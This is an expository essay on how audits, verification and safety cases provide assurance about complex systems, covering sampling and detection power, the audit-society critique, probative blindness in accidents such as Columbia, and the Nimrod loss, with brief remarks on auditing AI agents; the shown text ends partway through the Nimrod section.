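# How Audits and Verification Give Assurance about Complex Technical Systems, and Whether They Can Do So for AI Agents

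## What audits and verification are meant to establish

Assurance is justified confidence that a system behaves as claimed, held by people who cannot check it themselves. Most people cannot inspect an aircraft's wiring, a bank's accounts or a voting machine's program, so they rely on someone else to do it. Organisations produce assurance mainly through risk management, audits and verification. Risk management is the organised effort to find what could go wrong and make it less likely or less harmful. In an audit, someone other than those responsible examines evidence to judge whether a claim is true or whether practice meets a stated standard. Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its specification.

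People who work in safety often don't distinguish between making a system safer, finding out how safe it is, and demonstrating its safety to others. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, separate the three and use the word "assurance" only for the demonstration. They also note that regulators commonly assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger, which is true of some checks but plainly not of others. Detection power is the probability that a check would reveal a serious fault if one were present, and most of what follows depends on it.

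### Managing risk inside an organisation

An employer whose workshop has a metal press starts by listing the hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm, such as the press closing on a worker's hand. *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers to look round the premises, read old accident records and talk to the workers. It also tells them to consider non-routine jobs such as cleaning and maintenance, when someone may well have taken the press's guard off.

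The employer next estimates how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Both are high for a press that a worker feeds by hand all day. The employer then considers controls, starting with whether the workshop can remove the hazard altogether, perhaps by buying the parts ready-made. If not, it can redesign the job, replace the machine, reorganise the work so that fewer people go near it, or issue protective equipment.

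Some risk will remain, and the employer must judge whether it is acceptable. The British test is whether the employer has done everything "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble a further control would require. Finally, the employer checks whether the controls work, and checks again after a near miss or a change in staff, equipment or processes. ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the international standards body for organisations of any kind (ISO, 2018), describes the same cycle more abstractly as identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring risks.

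The cycle covers only the hazards listed at the start, so a hazard that nobody thought of gets no estimate and no control, however carefully the employer treats the rest. The cycle also differs from its written record. British employers with five or more staff must write down their significant findings, and HSE warns them in the same guidance not to "rely purely on paperwork". Outsiders, however, often see little else. In high-hazard industries, the written record can grow into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

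*An Introduction to Internal Control*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes internal control as the system of rules, processes and procedures by which an organisation tries to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. A single internal control is a routine meant to prevent or catch errors. For example, a company may prevent errors by requiring a second signature on large payments, or by forbidding the clerk who adds a supplier to the system from also paying that supplier. It may catch errors afterwards by comparing its books with the bank statement each month. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasises prevention.

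The usual way to divide responsibility for risks and controls is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the July 2026 revision kept the model's core structure. Operational managers own the risks and run the controls day to day. Specialists in risk, compliance or security advise, monitor and challenge those managers. Internal audit is separate from both groups and, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, gives objective assurance on governance, risk management and internal controls.

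This separation is incomplete. In the text that the July revision replaced, the IIA conceded that risk specialists are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice forms part of management's decisions. Internal auditors get their independence from answering to the board, having free access to people and data, and declining to give assurance on activities they run or recently ran. These safeguards address pressure from the auditee (the organisation, person or system under audit) but do less to prevent auditors from sharing its blind spots. Full independence requires both, and an auditor who has spent ten years in a company may take for granted the same things as everyone else there. External auditors are more detached, although the auditee often chooses and pays them.

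### An audit, step by step

Suppose a company states that a manager approves every large payment. An auditor cannot do much with that statement until it is clear what counts as large, whether one approval can cover a whole batch, and whether an email counts as approval.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies a method from ordinary assurance practice to AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions through tools. A claim becomes auditable once the parties have fixed the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They must fix these before anyone reads the records, or the auditor and the auditee can change the criteria to fit what they find. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the evidence, because it leaves these terms unspecified. The payment claim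 can pass if the company rewrites it as "Between January and December, under version 3 of the payments policy, a manager other than the person requesting payment approved each payment above $10,000 before the money left."

The auditor then needs access to the payment system, the approval log, the bank statements and the people who use them. If the company can withhold a record, the auditor could miss a fault that the record would have revealed.

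If there were 8,000 such payments, the auditor would probably test a sample. *AS 2315*, the sampling rule of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, gives an example in which the auditor will tolerate a deviation rate of up to 5% and tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%.

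If 5% of all payments lacked approval, the chance that a random sample of 60 would miss all of them is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. The sample therefore has a detection power of about 95% against a fault that common. If only 1% of payments lacked approval, the same sample would catch at least one about 45% of the time. If a dishonest manager had made a single fraudulent payment among the 8,000, the chance of drawing it would be 60 in 8,000, or less than 1%. The detection power of a check therefore depends on the kind of fault, and a procedure that is very good at finding widespread sloppiness can be nearly useless for finding a single theft.

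For this reason, auditors also pick out items that are unusually large or look suspicious. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, allows this but forbids projecting the results onto the other payments, since the auditor did not choose those items to be representative. Where software can test every item, the auditor may examine them all. Even examining every item does not remove the risk that the auditor will fail to recognise a forged approval.

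The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Watching them work is better, but it covers only the time when the auditor is present, and people may behave differently under observation.

Auditors test records for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events really happened, and for completeness, meaning that the record contains every event it should. To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for the event, for example by finding the payment on the bank's own statement. To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting from the bank statement and looking for the entry. Neither test can replace the other. As the PCAOB notes, an auditor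 who samples recorded items cannot discover omitted ones; to find sales that the company left out of its books, the auditor might start from shipping documents instead. This matters wherever an auditor relies on an audit trail, the records that allow reconstruction of what someone did and when, because every entry in a trail can be genuine even if other events are missing from it.

Refuting the company's claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One well-documented payment without approval is enough to refute it, even if other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs grounds for believing that no payment is missing from the record, and must then find that every payment complied or, when sampling, settle for a conclusion about the rate of violations. Zhao adds a third verdict, "undecidable", for cases in which a necessary record is missing. This seems right, because an auditor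 who finds no violation only because the log no longer exists has not established compliance.

The auditor then gives an opinion. In financial auditing, the opinion provides "reasonable assurance", which under PCAOB's *AS 1101* means that the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level, though not to zero. The auditee should then correct the problems the auditor found, and somebody should check whether it did. The opinion also becomes outdated over time. Developers alter AI systems constantly, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about such a system may become misleading within days or weeks.

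### Verification and validation

Audits and verification both take their criteria as given. Validation is the separate task of showing that the specification itself describes what people need.

A system can meet its specification even when the specification is inadequate. For example, a railway crossing's specification might require the barrier to close 20 seconds before a train arrives. If the barrier closes on time in a thousand tests, engineers have verified it, at least under the test conditions. But if a loaded farm vehicle needs 30 seconds to get across, the crossing is still dangerous. Repeating the test cannot reveal this fault, so someone has to observe the traffic. An audit can have the same limitation. It may confirm that a company follows its payments policy even though the policy sets the approval threshold so high that most thefts fall below it.

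In practice the two activities overlap. Rae and Alexander observe that trying to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements may expose ambiguity in the requirements as well as bugs in the design. Someone writing such a proof for the crossing has to decide what "arrives" means, and whether the 20 seconds start when the barrier begins to fall or when it is down. A vague requirement can go unnoticed through years of testing, but it is difficult to prove anything about it. However, a proof will not show that a clearly stated requirement is wrong.

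### The financial auditors' risk model

Financial auditors have a formula for how much checking is enough. It divides the danger into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that an account would contain a material misstatement, one large enough to matter, if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would then miss it, which makes it the complement of detection power. The product is audit risk, the chance that a material misstatement exists and gets past everyone:

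audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

An auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk and solves the formula for detection risk. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The company has complicated contracts and a new accounting system, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 0.8. The controls seem likely to stop a misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 0.5. The highest acceptable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.125. This means the tests may miss one material misstatement in eight, and the auditor picks a sample large enough to achieve that. If the auditor did not rely on the controls at all and set control risk at 1, the tests could miss only one in sixteen. Trusting the controls therefore lets the auditor use a smaller sample, which is dangerous if the trust has no basis.

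The 0.8 and the 0.5 are professional judgements rather than measurements, so their product is no more reliable than those judgements. The PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid that omits some relevant factors.

The PCAOB also describes the component risks as independent, which is harder to defend. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), by Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one of them inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will wrongly give both firms the same control risk, even though the same controls will miss more misstatements in a firm where more occur. Multiplying the risks is valid only if each is conditional on the ones before it, so the auditor has to estimate how often the controls would fail in a firm with that level of inherent risk.

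Two studies suggest that auditors do not make the mistake of treating inherent and control risk as unrelated. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied four inherent risk factors and the results of control tests. The auditors' judgements of the two risks rose and fell together. Dusenbury and colleagues likewise found that auditors based later assessments on earlier ones, and concluded that they seem capable of making combined judgements. This is somewhat reassuring, but adjusting a risk assessment in the right direction is easier than adjusting it by the right amount, and in a real audit, auditors rarely learn the true risk to compare it with.

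The worst case is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. All three safeguards depend on the managers' honesty, since dishonest managers may inflate the figures, override the second signature and give the auditor forged documents. If their dishonesty raises control risk to 0.9 and detection risk to 0.5, the product is 0.36, seven times what the auditor planned for.

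### What a clean report is worth

The risk model helps an auditor to plan. The reader of the finished report has a different problem: given that the auditor found nothing, how likely is it that a serious fault is there anyway? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Write p for the chance of a fault before the check and d for the check's detection power, and suppose for now that the check never raises a false alarm. Then

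chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, so that p is 20%. A check with 60% detection power finds the fault in 120 of the faulty systems and misses it in 80. Those 80 systems and the 800 sound ones all get clean reports, so 80 of the 880 clean reports, about 9%, are wrong. A check with 10% detection power misses 180 faults, so 180 of its 980 clean reports, about 18%, are wrong.

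| Detection power | Faulty systems missed, out of 200 | Clean reports | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10% | 180 | 980 | 18% |
| 60% | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2% |

The weak check has barely changed the reader's initial estimate of 20%, even though it may have cost as much as the strong one and the two reports may look alike.

By the same reasoning, the share of clean opinions that are wrong can be higher than the audit risk. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 accounts contain a material misstatement when the auditor arrives, and the auditor misses 50 of them, which gives an audit risk of 5%. But the auditor issues only 650 clean opinions, so about 8% of them are wrong.

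False alarms can have little effect on how much assurance a clean report gives, but they make the report uninformative if the check flags sound systems as often as faulty ones. If the check with 60% detection power also wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound systems, the chance of a fault after a clean report would be 10% instead of 9%. But if a check with 10% detection power also flagged a tenth of the sound systems, the chance of a fault after a clean report would be 20%, the same as before the check.

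How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If it also detects 60% of faults and its misses are independent of the first check's, only 32 of the 200 faults escape both, and the chance of a fault after two clean reports falls to about 4%. If it examines the same things in the same way, it misses the same 80 faults and the chance stays at 9%. Independence from the auditee's blind spots therefore matters a great deal, and the number of audits is a poor measure of assurance.

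All of this assumes that the reader knows the check's detection power, which is seldom true. Someone who thinks a check has a 60% chance of detecting a fault, when it really has a 10% chance, will put the chance of a fault at 9% when it is 18%. The difference is false assurance, the confidence created by a check that had little chance of finding a fault. Rae and Alexander call a safety activity "probatively blind" when it provides confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They apply the term to particular activities rather than to techniques, since even a good technique can be blind when the wrong people use it or on a particular occasion.

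Detection power is the measure for judging the audits of aircraft, factories, elections and AI systems in the cases that follow. Sometimes auditors can calculate it, as with a random sample. Sometimes experimenters can plant known faults and count how many the auditors find. Where neither is possible, a rougher method is to take a fault that came to light later and ask whether any of the earlier checks could have found it.

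## The argument that auditing has become a ritual

A check's ability to detect faults matters only if someone wants it to find them. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics and a former financial auditor, argued in the 1990s that much auditing instead serves to reassure people that someone is in control, which it can do even if the auditors learn nothing. He makes the argument most fully in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997).

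### How checking could spread without working

Auditing multiplied in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits of medicine, technology, teaching, the environment and value for money joined the audit of accounts. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability. British governments were giving public bodies more responsibility for running themselves but still wanted central control, and auditing seemed to allow both. The new audits were modelled on the financial audit, which exists because shareholders cannot watch the managers who spend their money. Using this model in hospitals and universities meant assuming that outsiders could not simply trust the people doing the work.

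However, outsiders can rarely tell how good an audit was. If a hospital gets a clean report and nothing goes wrong, the auditors may have checked carefully, or there may have been nothing to find. Accountants have long known of an "expectation gap" between what the public thinks financial auditors do, such as detecting fraud, and what they agree to do. Power argued that the gap suits auditors and regulators, since auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations and regulators can appear to have supervised. A collapse like Enron's sometimes exposes a bad audit, but most clean reports are never tested in this way.

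The work itself is also hard to audit. Few auditors could judge whether a surgeon operated well, and watching enough operations would take too long. But they can check that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations and that someone signed the review forms. Financial auditors had already shifted from checking the work to checking procedures when they began relying on a company's internal controls.

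An organisation that expects auditors to judge its procedures and records has a strong incentive to produce them. It may appoint compliance staff, write policies, and replace undocumented judgements with steps that leave a record. The auditors then check procedures and records that were created for the audit, and the organisation can pass without anyone having examined its work.

If Power is right, a check that misses almost every problem could stay in use for decades, because outsiders cannot see that it is weak and insiders have adapted to it. But his argument does not show that any particular audit is weak, since a signed review form may record a real review. Power also did not want to abolish auditing. In The Independent in 1994, he wrote that business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected that Britain had extended a narrow kind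 of audit too far, to the detriment of more local and face-to-face forms of accountability.

### Decoupling and colonisation

Power describes two ways auditing goes wrong. In decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit separate from the work. A compliance office writes the policies, fills in the forms and meets the auditors, while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit distorts the work itself. Teachers who know that inspectors will read their lesson plans may spend the evening on those instead of on pupils' essays. *In checking, we trust*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, summarised the underlying point as the claim that auditing imposes its own values on the activities it regulates.

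The idea of decoupling comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as plans, departments and procedures, because society regards them as signs of a well-run organisation. If following these structures literally would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps the two separate and avoids close inspection of the difference. Power added that inspection can itself become ceremonial.

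Decoupling and colonisation call for different remedies. Under decoupling, the records misdescribe the work, so an auditor could expose the problem by turning up unannounced and watching. Under colonisation, the records may be accurate, and more thorough checking would only confirm that the lesson plans exist and the teachers follow them. The problem is a failure of validation, because the standard no longer describes what pupils need.

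### The critics and Power's answers

In *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), the accounting scholar Josephine Maltby criticizes the 1994 essay in which Power first set out the thesis. She first objects that he declined to define an audit because he thought the idea of audit mattered more than what auditors do. Without a definition, anything called an audit can count as evidence for the thesis, and Maltby gives the example of a Scottish school project in which children carried out a "health audit" of their snacks.

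She also accuses Power of an "aversion to empirics". In 2003 he had written that researchers should concentrate on gathering evidence of auditing's negative consequences, and researchers who look for such evidence are likely to find some. Hood and colleagues, who compared public management in eight countries, found in 2004 that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called the thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters had looked only where the predicted outcome had already occurred. This is the most damaging objection, because a collection of bad audits, however large, does not show what proportion of audits are bad.

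Maltby's history includes some counterexamples. Small shareholders in the cotton mills of nineteenth-century Oldham appointed amateur auditors and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike's products in Vietnam, even though it was the kind of audit that a company commissions and pays for. Maltby objects that Power leaves out the people who want better audits because they could lose their jobs or savings through a bad one. She also suggests that the whole literature expresses educated professionals' anger at being made accountable. That may well be true of some of them, but professionals who resent an audit can still be right that it is useless.

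Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, likewise question Power's definition of audit and his account of why it spread, and think that auditing could play a more positive role than he generally allows. In *The audit society*, an essay of "second thoughts", Power (2000) conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that the audit explosion might turn out to be a British phenomenon. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) listed three weaknesses that critics had raised: he had concentrated on Britain, tended to sample on the dependent variable, and offered no mechanism by which the effects of auditing persist.

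Power proposes a mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), using an example he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A company's chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work helped him. She is pleased but thinks little more of it. Then her university has to report on the social impact of its research, and the dean urges her to use the email as evidence. She considers the exercise crude but complies. Her case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues start asking her for advice. Eventually she begins to seek such emails.

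Power describes this as a contest between "push", people's resistance to a crude measure of their work, and "pull", the appeal of seeing their performance recorded as fact. Repetition tends to weaken the push. At first people comply because they must, later they try to improve the measure, and eventually they produce the records unprompted. If they record their performance only occasionally, the process may stop at the first stage. Power adds that the process is not always harmful, since counting something like diversity can give it visibility it would otherwise lack in the organisation.

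The example makes it plausible that a worthless audit could persist. But the same process would also keep a useful audit going, so an audit's survival is not evidence of whether it is useful. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, Shore and Wright (2026) describe auditing as so pervasive that people barely notice it as something they could challenge. This raises a related difficulty, because if both protest against audits and the absence of protest support the thesis, people's attitudes cannot be used to test it. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) turns to how the argument must change now that digital systems are blurring the line between accounting and surveillance.

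### Probative blindness in four accidents

Rae and Alexander put the complaint into a form that evidence can contradict. In practice, they count a safety activity as "probatively blind" if people meant or believed it to provide new information about safety, but it did not change the beliefs of those who make decisions about designs and operations. They infer these beliefs from the decision makers' actions, assuming that the decision makers acted reasonably on what they believed.

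A check that changes nobody's beliefs is not necessarily weak, because even an excellent inspection of a sound aircraft will leave everyone believing it is sound. Rae and Alexander reduce this problem by studying accidents, where a fault was certainly present. They chose the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, deaths in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout of 2010 and the battery failures on Boeing's 787 airliner in 2013.

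For each case, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities in the official reports and removed those with another explanation: checks that nobody performed, checks that raised the alarm but led to no effective response, and activities that nobody expected to reveal the danger or that were unconnected with the accident. They classed the rest as blind. The sorting depends on the investigators' accounts, which Rae and Alexander took at face value, and some of it is debatable. For example, parts of the Columbia report suggest that managers knowingly accepted a risk, but Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence of this and classed the reviews as blind.

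Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Observers had seen the same section of foam, the left bipod ramp, come off on four earlier flights, most recently two flights before. The review after that loss declared the tank safe to fly, and an accompanying report gave a 99% chance that no foam would come off the area. The calculation left out several known losses, averaged the left ramp with the right one, and counted flights with no record of a loss as flights without one. A review after the accident put the chance of losing the left ramp at 10%, ten times the risk implied by the 99% figure. Dividing the four observed losses by the roughly 110 flights would have given nearly 4%, enough to cast doubt on the earlier estimate.

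NASA had another chance during the flight, when launch photographs showed the strike and a team of engineers assessed the damage. Their modelling tool, Crater, predicted dangerous damage. But the strike was far outside the tool's validated range, the engineer running it had used it only twice before, and the team thought it exaggerated damage. They judged the damage acceptable, though without much confidence. They also asked for outside images of the wing, but nobody passed the request on. Their doubts were conveyed less clearly as the result was passed up to the mission's managers, who had said before the analysis began that the strike was not a safety issue. The assessment therefore lost almost all of its limited detection power before it reached the managers, who could have acted on it.

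The Australian programme paid for insulation in private homes as an economic stimulus, and it drew many inexperienced workers into the trade. Four of them died, two by electrocution while fixing foil insulation with metal staples. Industry representatives had told officials at a meeting in February 2009 about similar deaths in New Zealand, but the officials did not ask for more information. Workshops in March and April then produced a register of the programme's risks that omitted training and workplace safety, which left the officials less aware of the danger than before.

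In the programme's first months, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations. The low percentage was probably not the main problem. If metal staples had pierced the foil in one roof in a hundred, inspecting 300 roofs chosen at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But the auditors were looking mainly for fraud, and they did much of their work from documents, which would not have revealed a staple however many they checked. Some officials had originally meant "fraud" to include incompetent installation, but the concern narrowed to money as it passed through the bureaucracy. The programme is a good example of Power's argument, because auditors checked what was easy to check rather than concentrating on the danger in the roofs.

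The Deepwater Horizon case fits his argument less well, because people did the actual testing rather than replacing it with paperwork. The tests detected the fault, but the people reading the results did not believe them. To check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched to see whether it rose again, which would mean that the seal was leaking. It rose repeatedly. The crew explained this as a "bladder effect", in which fluid outside the pipe was squeezing it, then ran the test on a different pipe and accepted that result. Laboratory tests of the cement had also produced three unfavourable results, which people blamed on the tests.

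Across the cases, Rae and Alexander identify four ways a check can leave beliefs unchanged. The analysts may miss the hazard or underrate it. They may find something odd and blame the test. Managers may examine bad news more critically than good news, as NASA's did when they required engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous. Or the analysts may be uncertain and fail to convey their uncertainty.

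Rae and Alexander offer what they call cautious hypotheses about the causes. People who already believe a system is safe tend to look for confirmation, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. Compliance can replace safety as the goal, and a team may count finding nothing as success. Managers may want certainty more than information. Analysts may lack the necessary skill or have little contact with the people who run the system. Finally, a team has little reason to find problems it has no time or money to fix.

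### Why accidents cannot show how common rituals are

Suppose that two industries each have 1,000 serious faults, and that checks catch 990 of them in one industry and 500 in the other. Investigators who study only the accidents caused by the remaining faults will find, in both industries, that earlier checks failed every time. The accidents can show how checks fail but not how often they succeed, which is selection on the dependent variable again. Rae and Alexander recognise this limit and call for studies of safety work where no accident has happened. They also think the conditions they describe exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that run dangerous systems. If so, those conditions cannot be enough to cause a disaster by themselves, because most of those organisations do not have one.

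Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae went on to study audits directly in 2024. They examined the effectiveness of 327 corrective actions (the changes required after an audit), according to *Do audits improve the safety of work*, the notes to a podcast episode with Ben Hutchinson. Hutchinson uses the term "audit masquerade" for audits that provide comfort and attend to documents but make little difference to safety. One likely cause is generic criteria, which can lead auditors to demand corrections unrelated to a company's real dangers. Corrective actions are worth studying because they record what an audit changed, but they cannot show what the auditors missed, so they cannot be used to measure detection power.

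### Evidence that audits can improve practice

The best evidence against the view that auditing is mere ceremony comes from medicine, where researchers have assigned audits at random. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often clinicians follow a professional standard, for example in prescribing, and gives them the results. *Audit and feedback* (2026), the latest review of the practice by the medical research network Cochrane, covers 292 trials published up to June 2020. In the 177 trials whose results could be pooled, audit and feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), enough to move a clinic from 60% to about 66%.

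The average gives larger trials more weight. The median of the 558 separate results was only 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of them showed no improvement or a decline. About two-fifths of the trials had a high risk of bias, and many combined the audit with training or reminders, which makes the effect of the audit itself harder to isolate. Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate. The evidence is enough to show that some audits change the work, but it also suggests that many do not.

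The effects were larger when the audit measured individuals rather than teams, compared them with the best performers, came with a plan of action, and involved a respected colleague the recipient already knew. Such an audit is much closer to the local, face-to-face accountability that Power wanted in 1994 than to an inspection of management systems. The evidence on these features is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. The previous Cochrane review, as summarised in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, linked repeated feedback to larger gains, but the new review links it to smaller ones.

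Another limitation is that the trials measure only whether clinicians improved at common, countable tasks after seeing their own results. Outsiders who rely on an audit, such as aircraft passengers, want to know whether it would have revealed a serious fault, perhaps a rare one that somebody had reason to hide. An audit of prescribing could raise standards across a hospital and still have no chance of exposing one dangerous surgeon. Better scores don't rule out colonisation either, since clinicians may improve at the measured tasks at the expense of other work.

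### Telling a ritual from a working audit

For the purposes of assurance, an audit is a ritual if the auditors would have reached the same result whether or not the system had a serious fault. Solemn language, standard forms and bored participants are poor evidence of ritual, because an effective audit may have them too. It is more useful to ask what result would have counted as a failure, and whether anyone decided this in advance. The Deepwater Horizon crew could explain away each bad reading partly because they were free to change the test as they went. The auditors must also examine something that the fault would have changed, and faults in home insulation did not change the paperwork. Finally, a bad result has to reach someone who is able and willing to stop the work.

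The number of problems that auditors report does not show whether an audit is a ritual. A long list may consist of missing signatures, and a short one may mean either that the system is sound or that the auditors are not looking. A better method is to re-examine a random sample of what the auditors passed. Suppose that the Australian auditors had checked 2,000 homes and correctly flagged 20 as dangerous, and that electricians then inspected 300 of the other 1,980 and found 15 dangerous roofs. That would suggest that about 99 dangerous roofs had passed the audit and that its detection power was about 17%. Repeating this across a representative range of ordinary audits would begin to show how common rituals are. The method works badly for rare faults, because even a thorough second inspection will probably find none. For those, the experimenter has to plant a fault without telling the auditors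 and see whether they find it.

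## The Nimrod aircraft and its safety case

The Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), already had a serious design fault when engineers began to study its hazards in 2001. They worked for nearly four years and set out their findings in a safety case, but neither they nor the people responsible for checking their work recognised how dangerous the fault was. In September 2006 the fault caused a fire that killed 14 people. The accident has become a standard example in the dispute over whether safety cases uncover danger or only produce paperwork.

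### From fixed rules to safety cases

Until 1974, British employers mostly followed separate safety rules for each industry. These rules specified exactly what to do, and the authorities added to them after accidents. According to Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a government committee found that employers tended to comply with such rules without thinking, and so missed other ways of reducing risk. The committee also found that the rules took so long to make that many were out of date before or soon after they came into force. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 therefore set goals and let employers decide how to meet them.

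Offshore oil operators had to start writing safety cases after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Zotov (2021) argues in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that a rule about fire-fighting water was counterproductive on Piper Alpha, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have been much more effective. Rule-makers cannot know the layout of every platform, but operators should know their own. An inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen resulted in 1992 regulations that required a safety case for each offshore installation. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Cullen saw a safety case as a way for operators to demonstrate safety to themselves, and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

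This made the regulator's job harder. An inspector can check a rule about hoses by counting them, but judging a safety case means following an argument, and a skilled writer can make a weak argument persuasive.

### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim about a particular system in particular conditions, because an aircraft that is safe on short training flights may not be safe when it refuels in the air over a war zone. Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test directly against evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the small claims and why they together establish the large one. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work the manual draws on, warns that people often neglect the argument and leave readers to guess what the test reports are supposed to prove.

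Suppose that an aircraft has fuel tanks near a duct carrying air at 400 degrees. The main claim might be that the risk of losing the aircraft to a fire around the duct is acceptably low, both on patrol and during refuelling in the air. The argument is that a fire needs fuel and a hot surface in the same place, and that the aircraft could survive a fire if something put it out quickly. It rests on three smaller claims:

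- Fuel seldom reaches the compartment that holds the duct. The evidence could be repair records of leaks and a flight trial showing where spilled fuel goes.
- The duct's surface is too cool to ignite fuel. The evidence could be temperature readings in flight and inspections of the insulation on aircraft in service.
- Detectors and extinguishers would stop a fire in the compartment. The evidence could be tests of that equipment.

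A critic can now identify possible weaknesses in the argument. If the compartment has no extinguisher, the whole argument depends on keeping fuel and heat apart. The seals and insulation that do this both deteriorate with age, so they may fail together. The argument also assumes that the engineers have thought of every route by which fuel could reach the duct, and evidence about the known routes cannot establish that.

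### The loss of XV230

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out in a compartment in its lower fuselage after it had refuelled in the air during a mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had collected in the compartment and a hot duct had ignited it.

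The government then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the fault to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a "cross-feed" duct that carried hot air. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system fed by the same duct, which kept the duct hot during flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace made the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent. If a tank overfilled during refuelling, a relief valve could release fuel just ahead of the compartment, which could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

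Haddon-Cave thought that this overflow was the most likely source of the fuel, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely. If he was right about the overflow, quite possibly nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the valve and the duct worked as designed, and that the crew and maintenance staff had done their jobs correctly. Verifying each part against its specification would not have revealed the danger, because it came from putting the parts together. Finding it required someone to consider everything in and around that compartment at once, as a safety case is meant to do.

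### How each check failed

Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod commissioned most of the work on its safety case from BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, and had the defence technology company QinetiQ as its independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

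The safety case contained false statements bearing on all three of the smaller claims in the example above, as the Military Aviation Authority documents:

| Claim | According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel seldom reaches the compartment | A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |
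| The duct will not ignite fuel | The duct was in use only while the engines started, and had insulation | The duct was in use throughout the flight; the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| Equipment would stop a fire | The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |

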